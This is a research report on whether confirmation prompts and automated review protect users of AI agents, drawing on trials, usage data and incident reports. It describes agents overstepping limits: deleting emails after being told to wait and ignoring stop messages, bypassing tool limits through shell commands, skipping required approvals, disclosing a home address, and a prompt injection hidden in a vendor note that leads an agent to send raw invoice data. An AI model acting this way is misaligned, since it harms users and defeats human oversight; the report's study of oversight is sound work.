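*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (2010) describes the other trial, in which Strom and colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians in Philadelphia to standard practice or to an alert that they couldn't easily override. The alert appeared when someone ordered warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. Clinicians dropped the order in 57 percent of cases with the new alert, compared with 14 percent under standard practice.

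By that measure the alert worked very well, but the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that patients needed. Two patients had to wait for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The trial was too small to show whether the alert prevented enough bleeding to make up for these delays.

The harm from a wrong refusal (*M* in the formula for the value of a prompt) can be very large for a sick patient. It is usually smaller for an agent's user, but a cheap fare can disappear during a delay, and a blocked payment could leave someone without electricity. A regulator that required agents to make approval difficult would need to count these losses too.

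### The order button

Since June 2014, the EU's Consumer Rights Directive has required any button that places a paid online order to carry only the words "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. If it doesn't, the customer isn't bound by the contract. Germany introduced its own version in August 2012, mainly to stop websites from luring people into paid subscriptions with offers that looked free.

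The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the rule strictly. In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), a customer had reserved hotel rooms through Booking.com by clicking a button labelled "complete booking" in German. The customer never arrived, and the hotel claimed €2,240 in cancellation fees. The Court held that only the words on the button count, even if the rest of the page makes the obligation to pay obvious. It left the German court to decide whether "complete booking" was clear enough.

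Unlike the other precedents, the rule fixes the wording of the most important message, which stops firms from obscuring it, and keeps the message short enough to read at a glance. It also gives firms a strong reason to comply, because a firm that breaks it can lose the sale.

It is much less clear whether the rule prevents unwanted purchases, because there is very little data on outcomes. Court cases show that some firms used the wrong wording, but not how many customers changed their minds because of the required wording. Prosecutions, news coverage and customers' growing experience could also have reduced complaints about subscription traps. Germany adopted the rule early, so comparing it with countries that adopted it later could have helped researchers separate these causes.

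If the Lisbon agent clicks the button, the traveller may never see the warning. The rule would then protect the traveller only if the agent added its own confirmation step, passing on the warning before it clicked.

### Why some of these steps worked better

The most reliable steps depended least on anyone's attention. A thief with a stolen card number can't pay without the right phone, and an alert that doctors can almost never override stops an order whether or not they agree with it. But such steps also burden people with legitimate reasons to go ahead, such as shoppers who give up and patients who wait for their medicine. They are therefore easiest to justify when most of the actions they block are unwanted, and harder to justify for AI agents if, as seems likely, most of what an agent proposes is fine.

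Steps that depended on attention had uneven results. The checklist worked well in Norway, where researchers introduced it carefully, but had little measurable benefit in Ontario, where hospitals mainly had to report that they used it. The customised warfarin alert required an answer but changed nothing. A mandate for agents that only required a prompt and a recorded approval might achieve as little as the checklist did in Ontario.

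None of these studies isolates the effect of the pause. Hospitals introduced the checklist together with training and conversations between colleagues, and strong customer authentication combines a message with an identity check. A fingerprint check might stop a thief even if the message has no effect, so a fall in fraud doesn't show that the message worked. The studies also didn't plant known mistakes, so they can't provide a catch rate comparable with one for an agent's prompts.

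A regulator could learn more by copying the Norwegian design. It could introduce the requirement to groups of developers in random order, rather than to all of them on the same day, and record unwanted payments, wrong refusals and abandoned tasks throughout. If unwanted payments fell in each group soon after its start date, the confirmation step would be a much more convincing explanation than it is for most of the changes described here.

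## Experiments with people approving an AI agent's actions

Researchers have recently begun planting known bad actions among an agent's requests and counting how many people refuse, which the hospital and payment studies didn't do. In the two most useful experiments, both from August 2026, people refused about 60 percent of the bad actions in one and 14 percent in the other. A regulator who read only one of them could conclude that confirmation steps work fairly well or hardly at all, depending on which one they read.

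### Seven unrequested actions in one day

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 US residents who don't work in software supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks were sorting out an inbox, arranging a trip to the airport and finishing some travel plans. These tasks needed 11 of the actions, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages, and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

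Some participants approved or refused each action. Others had automated review, in which an AI model had already sorted the actions. It let eight run and passed ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. The rest set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

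| | Approving every action | Automated review | Own standing rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People achieved these rates without refusing everything. The agent completed 94.1 percent of the needed actions when people had to approve each one and 96.9 percent under automated review, and completion was also high under standing rules.

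Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approving every action did (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They also blocked about 15 points less than automated review, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules did not reliably save time either.

The main reason is that participants mostly used the rules to put off deciding. They set 114 of their 140 rules (81.4 percent) to "ask", so most of the overreach came back to them as prompts. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. Participants decided the other 199 and approved 133 of them. For private information, "never" would have blocked two overreach actions without blocking anything the tasks needed, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".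 That choice was reasonable because they couldn't have known this in advance, but it worked out worse than "never" would have.

It is less clear why this group approved two-thirds of the overreach it was asked about, compared with 40 percent among people who were asked to approve every action. Some of the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so didn't see certain prompts, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. But the 39.6 percent in the table already includes the actions that "never" rules stopped, so this can't explain the whole difference. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

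The comparison is also weaker because the groups weren't fully randomized. Yan first assigned participants at random, but later recruited people only for the standing-rules group, to bring its size closer to the others. Only 16 of its 35 members came from the original assignment. When only those 16 are counted, the gap between this group and the one that approved every action is 25 points rather than 20, so the later recruits probably didn't create the result.

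Some overreach is welcome, so the 59.6 percent doesn't exactly measure how often people caught unwanted actions. Of the 34 people asked to approve every action, 30 let the agent call the airport, and many of them may have been glad of the help. The group refused the other six overreach actions 68 percent of the time. But before the task, participants had answered questions about similar actions, and those in the standing-rules group went on to approve 24 of 56 overreach actions of a kind they had said the agent should never take. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the details, but others probably weren't paying enough attention.

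The automated review in this experiment couldn't block anything by itself. If it had blocked all ten actions it referred to people, it would have stopped every overreach action, but also three that the user needed (the airport ride, the removal of a promotional email and the deletion of a duplicate itinerary). The people who decided instead were much better at allowing needed actions than at stopping overreach. They approved roughly nine in ten of the needed actions, but also 46 percent of the overreach.

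### One dangerous command among many

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger experiment by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

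Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated review, which can block actions by itself. The review blocked 937 of them (89 percent).

The automated review blocked 800 commands that testers approved. It missed 116 others, and testers refused only six of those, or about 5 percent, so they were a poor backup for the review. A firm that required approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, hardly more than with the review alone.

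Refusals also fell during the session, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated review's rate didn't change. This fits the prediction that catch rates fall as prompts accumulate. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If the timing depended on how a session unfolded, the people who saw the command late may have been less careful to begin with. Still, trials of repeated warnings have found habituation, so it probably explains at least part of the decline.

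Anthropic published these results while announcing that automated review would become the default in Claude Code, so it had a commercial interest in a favourable comparison. It did not report how often the testers or the automated review wrongly refused actions in this experiment, so the 89 percent figure is hard to judge. The low figure for people is harder to dismiss, because the testers only had to refuse one clearly dangerous command.

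### Why the two results differ so much

Session length explains little of the 46-point gap between the studies. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, while some of Anthropic's testers saw more than 50. But even early in a session, Anthropic's testers refused only about 17 percent of dangerous commands. If every dangerous command had appeared early, the gap would have shrunk by 3 or 4 points.

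Low stakes don't explain much of the gap either, because the stakes were low in both studies. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and Yan's participants only imagined their bank accounts and private messages. This may have made both groups careless, so real users might do somewhat better than either.

Rarity is a more promising explanation. Overreach made up 39 percent of the prompts for Yan's participants who approved everything, while each tester saw only one dangerous command in a session. Wolfe, Horowitz and others have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) confirms this for people labelling images. As targets became more common, people missed fewer and raised more false alarms. In one of the studies, they missed more than half of the targets when only 10 percent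 of the images had one. Combining several people's judgments usually reduced mistakes, but it led to even more missed targets when targets were rare, because most people were making the same mistake.

Missing rare errors isn't always careless. Suppose something about a prompt bothers the user for 60 percent of bad actions and 6 percent of good ones, roughly the refusal rates of Yan's participants who approved everything. With *p* again as the share of actions that are unwanted, *c* as the 60 percent and *w* as the 6 percent, the chance that a worrying prompt really is bad is

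*p* × *c* ÷ (*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *w*)

A user's worry about an action is justified 86 percent of the time when 39 percent of actions are bad, but only 9 percent of the time when 1 percent are bad. In the second case, a sensible user might learn to ignore the worry. A more reliable agent can therefore lead even a user who is paying full attention to catch a smaller share of bad actions.

But the rarity of overreach can't fully explain why people approve it. Under Yan's automated review, 70 percent of the prompts were about overreach, and people had about 12 seconds for each prompt instead of 8. They still blocked slightly less overreach than people who saw all 18 actions.

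The content of the prompts probably matters too. A prompt that says "Read your private messages" is much easier to judge than a line of code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. No experiment has tested this by showing the same actions to some people in plain words and to others as raw commands, but in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) varied how much a prompt revealed.

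In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Malicious instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

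Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each person saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
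| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

With the share of unsafe requests held constant, better prompts raised the catch rate by 31 percentage points. Most of the gain came from adding facts. Rearranging them had an uncertain benefit of about 8 points after adjustment, with an interval that included zero. Bucher and colleagues had found that irrelevant detail makes decisions worse, but here people needed the extra detail to see the problem. The added detail also doubled the time per decision and increased wrong refusals.

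The facts in this experiment's prompts were always correct. In real use, software would have to find those facts. Hossain and colleagues tested that software separately, and it detected 89 percent of 120 violations. In the other cases, a user could have seen a detailed and reassuring prompt for a forbidden action.

Poor wording is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's result than it seems, though, since the company describes the commands as clearly dangerous and the people reading them had signed up for a coding study. How people understood their job may matter more. Yan told participants, "Your job is to make decisions as it acts", and had just asked them whether an agent should buy extras or read private messages without a request, so they knew almost exactly what to look for. Anthropic's testers had coding work to finish, and the prompts interrupted it.

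Another experiment had a similar result. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6 percent noticed anything wrong. Catch rates were between 40 and 76 percent in the two studies where approving actions was the main job, and far lower in the two where people were busy with something else. The studies differ in many other ways, so they only suggest that being busy makes people notice less. If it does, this may matter in ordinary use, because someone who has asked an agent to arrange a trip is usually doing something else.

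The most likely explanation is that rarity and distraction account for most of the gap and harder wording adds to it. For rare errors in everyday use, a regulator should probably expect a catch rate much closer to 14 percent than to 60 percent. The rate might be higher for a plain question about the user's own money and lower late in a long session.

Even 14 percent can be enough to justify a prompt before a large payment. By the earlier formula, with the same assumptions about wrong refusals and the user's time, a prompt before a €300 payment is worthwhile if at least about one in 420 such payments is unwanted. For a €10 payment, the threshold is about one in 15.

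### Confidence in finished work

Other experiments asked people to judge work that an agent had already completed. They are less direct evidence about confirmation steps, but they show what happens when people rely on an agent's account of its work, as they often must when they read a confirmation prompt.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with 12 people each, using Magentic-UI, an agent that can browse the web. In the first, people asked it how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only half of the people affected noticed.

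The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. People recognised 39 percent of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because different summaries came with different tasks. People often explained that they had accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable. Plan approval could have the same problem, since a sensible plan to search for flights, compare prices and book the cheapest can still end with a ticket for the wrong day.

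In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared Magentic-UI's ordinary display with a version that added the checklist, highlighted evidence and links. People judged 77.1 percent of answers correctly with the new display and 72.9 percent with the old one, a difference of two answers out of 48. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.82 on a seven-point scale with the new display, up from 3.64 with the old one. The sample is too small to rule out a real gain in accuracy, but the extra confidence in wrong answers was clearly unhelpful.

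The checklist's green ticks may have contributed, because they appeared whenever the agent's log recorded a requirement as met, even if the log was wrong. A prompt that shows the Lisbon traveller a tick beside "arrives before the conference" could do similar harm, because the agent would be checking its own work. A safer prompt would show the arrival time and the conference's start time side by side, taken directly from the ticket and the calendar.

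*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found the same overconfidence among 36 people who programmed with a coding agent. Each person completed six tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the supplied checks, and in two it passed the checks despite a hidden defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. People fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome (39 percent). In 79 percent of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

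In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the required checks, but often the extra work couldn't have revealed the defect. In one task, for example, the code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Running the supplied example again wouldn't show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would. In five cases, people ran a test that exposed the defect but misread the result. Asking users to check more carefully may therefore achieve little unless the prompt also tells them what to compare.

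Beginner programmers fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, but people who often used agents did no better than others. This supports the idea that users are better at catching errors in subjects they already understand.

People were also more likely to fix a hidden defect right after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it could easily be due to chance. If the difference is real, the alertness that follows a mistake may last for only one or two successes, which would make it nearly useless with an agent that rarely fails.

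The effect of feedback may last longer. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants which of their solutions were wrong. In the next three tasks, the share of hidden defects that participants fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. Practice could explain some of the rise, but an agent that occasionally tested its users and told them what they had missed might keep them more alert than one that only asked for approval.

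### When to ask

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, compared two ways of asking people to confirm an agent's work, either only at the end of a task or also at points along the way. They chose those points with a formula that minimised the expected total time. It balanced the time people need to check the work against the time they would need to find a mistake and have the agent redo everything after it.

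The 48 participants supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Checking along the way reduced the average time per task by 13.5 percent, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81 percent of participants preferred it. The benefit depended on when the agent made a mistake. People saved about 29 percent of their time when the mistake came early and about 2 percent when it came in the middle, but they took 4.5 percent longer when it came late. This favours asking the Lisbon traveller about the dates before booking anything, since the hotel and the message to the colleague both depend on them.

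These savings also depend on the agent failing often. Six of every seven tasks contained a mistake, and the formula assumed that the agent got between 87.5 and 93 percent of steps right. At 91 percent per step, a 12-step task has a 32 percent chance of finishing without an error. At 99.5 percent, the chance is 94 percent, so most of the extra checks would take time without finding anything. Zhou and colleagues also measured time rather than the share of errors users caught, and a user can redo a shopping cart but can't take back the purchase of a non-refundable ticket. For irreversible actions, the reason to ask is the size of the loss, so a formula that minimises time would put the checks in the wrong places.

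An earlier experiment gives a more favourable picture of human oversight. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, had 22 people use websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised eight by watching recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator. They could pause the recording, or skip it to show that they disagreed.

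When supervising an agent, people avoided 10 of the 16 kinds of manipulation more often than when they worked alone. Avoidance of pre-ticked boxes, for example, rose from 33 to 80 percent. They did equally well on four kinds and worse on two. Participants almost always examined the agent's action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm something, such as placing an order. This is encouraging for confirmation steps, but participants saw only eight recordings and knew their task was to watch the agent.

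Participants often avoided a manipulation by stopping the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, without noticing the trick. This protects people, but it would also lead them to refuse actions that were fine, and the avoidance rates don't count those mistakes. Participants' attention also narrowed to whatever the agent was doing. They reported noticing fewer manipulations than when they worked alone, and some never looked at the products the agent hadn't chosen. A prompt that reads only "Buy this one?" might similarly lead the traveller to check the price of the selected flight without wondering whether there was a better one.

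### What no experiment has tested

No experiment has tested a prompt written to a regulator's specification. For example, nobody has compared the catch rates of developers' usual prompts and prompts that follow IMDA's advice to be short and clear. The results above give reasons to expect problems with IMDA's advice, since Hossain and colleagues' shortest prompt had the lowest catch rate, and the confidence score that IMDA suggests could mislead people in the same way as a green tick.

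The prompts in these experiments also came from researchers, or from a company that wanted to know how often people would miss a danger. A regulator would need to test the prompts that firms use under a mandate, because prompts made for an experiment would probably be better than those.

No one has isolated the effect of making the agent wait for approval. Yan suggests that for reversible actions, an agent could show a short countdown and go ahead unless the user cancels. An experiment could randomly assign people to an agent that uses this countdown or one that waits for approval, with the same words on the screen. If both groups caught equally many bad actions, a regulator could allow the countdown, which is less disruptive, for actions that users can undo.

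All of these experiments lasted a single session and used invented tasks or somebody else's files. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticizes the wider research on overseeing AI, much of which consists of controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. A person who has used an agent for a year may trust it more, but may also have learned which mistakes it tends to make.

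A more realistic trial seems feasible. If 200 people each received 20 prompts a day from their own agents for four weeks, and one prompt in 100 were a planted error, researchers would see about 1,100 decisions on bad actions, slightly more than Anthropic did. They could randomly vary the wording and number of prompts, and count wrong refusals by asking people afterwards about the actions they refused. As in Anthropic's experiment, the planted errors could appear only in the text on the screen, so nobody who approved one would lose money.

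## Usage data, interviews and incident reports from agents in use

Records from agents in everyday use show what people approve in their own work over months, which a single-session experiment can't. Most published records come from coding agents. Nobody planted known errors for people to catch, so the records show how often people approve an action but rarely whether they should have.

### Approvals, refusals and standing rules

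Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its prompts about single actions, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. But they reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval.

Anthropic thinks the 97 percent approval rate suggests that many users approve by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Like IMDA's override rate, the approval rate can't distinguish between these explanations. But it does limit how many unwanted commands users could have caught, because they refused only 3 percent. If 10 percent of the commands were unwanted, users caught at most 30 percent of those.

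A high approval rate may just mean that an agent mostly proposes sensible actions. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers automated review of actions that would take it outside its sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the automated reviewer, which doesn't suffer from fatigue, approves around 99 percent of the actions it checks.

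An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported an approval rate of 93 percent, so the share of refusals has since more than halved. This could be due to growing approval fatigue or to improvements in the agent.

The 39 percent figure for plans also doesn't measure how often people catch problems. A plan has many parts to disagree with, and people may reject a plan just to ask for a change before work starts. Still, the gap suggests that people engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones.

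Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allows certain shell commands without a prompt. Shell commands are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer, and some of these rules are very broad. A rule that allows any Python command, for example, also allows a Python program that deletes every file. Anthropic reports 43 percent for rules of roughly this kind and 5 percent for rules that allow any shell command, but it's unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules.

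A quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts switched off. This can be sensible in a sandbox where the agent can do little damage, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of these sessions ran in one. The 97 percent also leaves out every action that a rule or setting let through, so people look at a smaller share of the agent's actions than the number of approvals might suggest.

New users let every action run automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. That share rises with experience, as the theory of disclosure would predict, but experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people who have used it about ten times. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets this as a change in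 how people supervise rather than a loss of interest. That seems plausible, although people who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it. Interrupting works well when the agent is writing code that can be corrected, but it would often come too late to stop the agent from buying a non-refundable ticket.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm done under manual approval and under automated review. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, and only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action and how severe any harm was on a scale from 0 to 10. Deleting rows from a company's live database would score 7 for severity.

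Among flagged sessions under manual approval, 6.3 percent contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent under automated review.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions rather than of all sessions, so they don't establish that people let through more than twice as much serious harm. If there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, with serious harm in six of each, and the safety system flagged 95 of the manual sessions and 250 of the automated ones, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent even though both kinds were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind.

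Users also chose which kind of approval to use. Someone working on a live database might prefer manual approval, which Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes, so the manual sessions may have been riskier to begin with.

It is also unclear whether anyone saw the harmful actions beforehand. Under manual approval, a broad standing rule can let a command run without a prompt, whereas automated review does not apply the broadest rules. Other users may have read a prompt carefully but misunderstood it. Inattention probably contributed, given how few testers refused a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment, but this comparison can't show how much.

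According to Anthropic's earlier post, automated review wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. It also missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what an employee authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the review identified the danger but wrongly treated something the employee had said as permission.

Some of those 52 actions were in the test because an employee had refused them, so people do catch overreach in real work. Anthropic conceded that automated review is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

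### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm and the rest describe security attacks or weaknesses.

Faults in user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reported incidents. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31, the confirmation prompt didn't make the action's effect clear. Some incidents involved both faults.

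One example is a request to Codex to replace a single word in a file. Codex responded with a confirmation prompt containing a dense script of several commands, and offered to stop asking about the command that edits files. A user who accepted the offer would have given up future checks on that command after seeing a script they probably couldn't read.

Frequent prompts that are also hard to understand give users a reason to switch them off, because doing so saves a lot of time and removes little protection. Stricter protection can also lead users to switch it off. One user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its protection against deletion so that it could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

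These counts can't show how often prompts fail, because people report disasters, not the times they refused a bad command. The categories also don't separate out users who approved a clear prompt without thinking, and few people would publicly admit to that. So the 105 reports are good evidence that missing and obscure prompts cause harm, but they provide little evidence of how common inattention is.

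Problems with user review also contributed to fewer reports than either of the other two main sources of trouble, the AI model (168 reports) and the software around it, including its protections (218). Better confirmation prompts alone would therefore leave many of the problems unsolved.

### How practitioners decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the detailed questions about permissions.

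Of those 107 people, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. Many look for a particular detail, such as the file name, instead of reading everything. One interviewee who reads requests and approves them manually called it exhausting. Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

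About 77 percent of practitioners look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly all are more willing to let an agent read something than change it. Most are also less willing to approve an action that doesn't fit the task, and 62 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

This is a sensible way to ration attention, and it would produce a high approval rate if most requests were routine. It works less well when a harmful action looks routine, for example when a familiar command runs an unfamiliar script.

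Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference. People may approve the same request ten times because they trust the agent, are tired or have a deadline. One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another had three hours to deliver some work and said they read nothing. A third of survey respondents said they had become less careful over time.

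Whether people approve an action also depends on the setting. Several interviewees were more careful at work than on personal projects, or less careful when the agent was in a sandbox. So an approval given on a test project is poor evidence of what the same person wants on a live one.

Agents that learn when to ask from past approvals could treat approvals given out of fatigue as permission. High accuracy in predicting approvals wouldn't rule this out. A program that predicted "approve" for every Claude Code prompt would be right 97 percent of the time but would never stop an unwanted action.

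People were describing their own behavior, and may remember being more careful than they were. Salerno and colleagues recruited partly through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views about permissions may be overrepresented. The reasons people gave for approving are more useful than the exact percentages.

### What commercial agents ask

In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner tried five products from Anthropic and OpenAI, including some that people use for everyday tasks (*How Agents Ask for Permission*, 2026).

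| Product | What they found |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked before every action that had a permission setting, with no way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Had no permission settings for the browser it controlled, and opened Gmail without asking |
| Claude chatbot | Sometimes created an email draft without asking, although the user had chosen "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Asked for access to a folder, but the user couldn't later withdraw it from that session |
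| Codex | Asked by default, with optional automated review that covered the whole session |

The Claude chatbot's behaviour is the most troubling for a regulator, because it sometimes skipped the confirmation step described on screen. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. An unsent draft is fairly harmless, but users had no setting that guaranteed a prompt and could only block the action entirely.

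Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents often make people choose between constant prompts and automated review that they can't properly see or control. They tested only two companies' products, which change quickly, and didn't measure how users responded.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) used public documentation to review 21 agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen could ask for approval while the agent worked, 16 let people limit where it could act, and 14 accepted written rules. Only two offered any way to narrow permissions that had become too broad. A user who clicks "always allow" may therefore find it hard to reverse that choice later.

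Wang and colleagues treat the popularity of these features as evidence that human involvement is more reliable than full automation. But firms may include prompts because they are cheap to build or because they shift responsibility to the user. Since April, some firms have also begun dropping routine confirmation, just as regulators start to ask for it. Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August and announced the same change for most Claude apps in October.

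### An instruction to ask and an enforced stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Yue's instructions included "don't action until I tell you to" (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026), but the agent began deleting emails anyway.

Screenshots show that Yue asked at 6:00 p.m. what was going on, then over the next three minutes sent the agent three increasingly urgent messages telling it to stop, but it carried on. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Yue's post about the incident had close to 10 million views by early March, according to Fortune (2026).

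The same approach had earned Yue's trust by working for weeks on a small test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Yue said the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which software shortens the record of a long session to make room for more. The instruction to wait was lost in the process.

Yan uses the case to show that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily an enforced limit. Yue had asked for a confirmation step, but it depended on the agent remembering the request and obeying it. Separate software enforcing that step would have held each deletion until Yue approved it, whatever the agent remembered. The case is therefore evidence against relying on an agent's promise to ask, but it doesn't show whether Yue would have read the confirmation prompts.

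Similar failures have occurred in other cases. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 28 reports in which compaction removed the user's instructions and 38 in which the agent ignored instructions it still had. A more capable model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow one that compaction had removed.

Wang and colleagues found that rules written in plain language usually work only if the model follows them, while enforced rules usually need a developer or administrator. People without technical skills are therefore the most exposed to this weakness. OpenClaw, for example, had enforceable rules by April, but they were in a configuration file that few ordinary users would know how to edit.

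Agents can sometimes get around even an enforced stop. In 77 of the 290 reports, an agent could bypass limits on its built-in tools by using shell commands, for example to read a file it wasn't supposed to open. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. Requiring confirmation before one particular command is therefore much weaker than requiring it before any action with the same effect.

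### From programmers to shoppers and patients

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who write software. The Lisbon traveller would use an agent far less often and would see different kinds of prompts.

Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a separate Anthropic study, and some may see hundreds of prompts in a day. In Anthropic's experiment, the refusal rate was lowest after 50 or more prompts. A shopper who approved three purchases a week would take about four months to reach 50, and their attention could partly recover between purchases. Approval fatigue should therefore be less of a problem for occasional shopping, though an agent that also handled email and files could ask much more often.

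Shoppers mostly judge familiar things such as prices and dates, and spending their own money may make them more careful. They would probably do worse with prompts about data access or software settings. If people who work with commands every day find some prompts unreadable, most other users will too.

People who don't work in software may be less likely to switch prompts off. Many programmers write broad "allow" rules, whereas Yan's participants, none of whom worked in software, chose "ask" for 81 percent of theirs. But the difference could come from experience rather than occupation. Yan's participants set their rules before using the agent, and they might have chosen differently after a month of prompts.

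Some mistakes are also harder to undo than others. Programmers can undo many errors because they often keep earlier versions of their files. Shoppers can't always reverse a purchase, and nobody can take back a private message once someone has read it. Michael and Roesner cite a September 2026 Guardian report that Meta's agent Muse gave out a user's home address without permission and sent a buyer to the house.

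The evidence from coding is even weaker for patients, because none of these studies covers agents that arrange medical care, and programmers' approval rates do not show how a worried or seriously ill person would respond. Studies of consent forms and prescription alerts are more relevant, although they concern different decisions.

The users of coding agents are becoming more varied. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that knowledge workers other than developers make up about 20 percent of the more than 5 million people who use Codex each week. Separate approval figures for this group would help show whether the 97 percent reflects the habits of programmers or of users in general.

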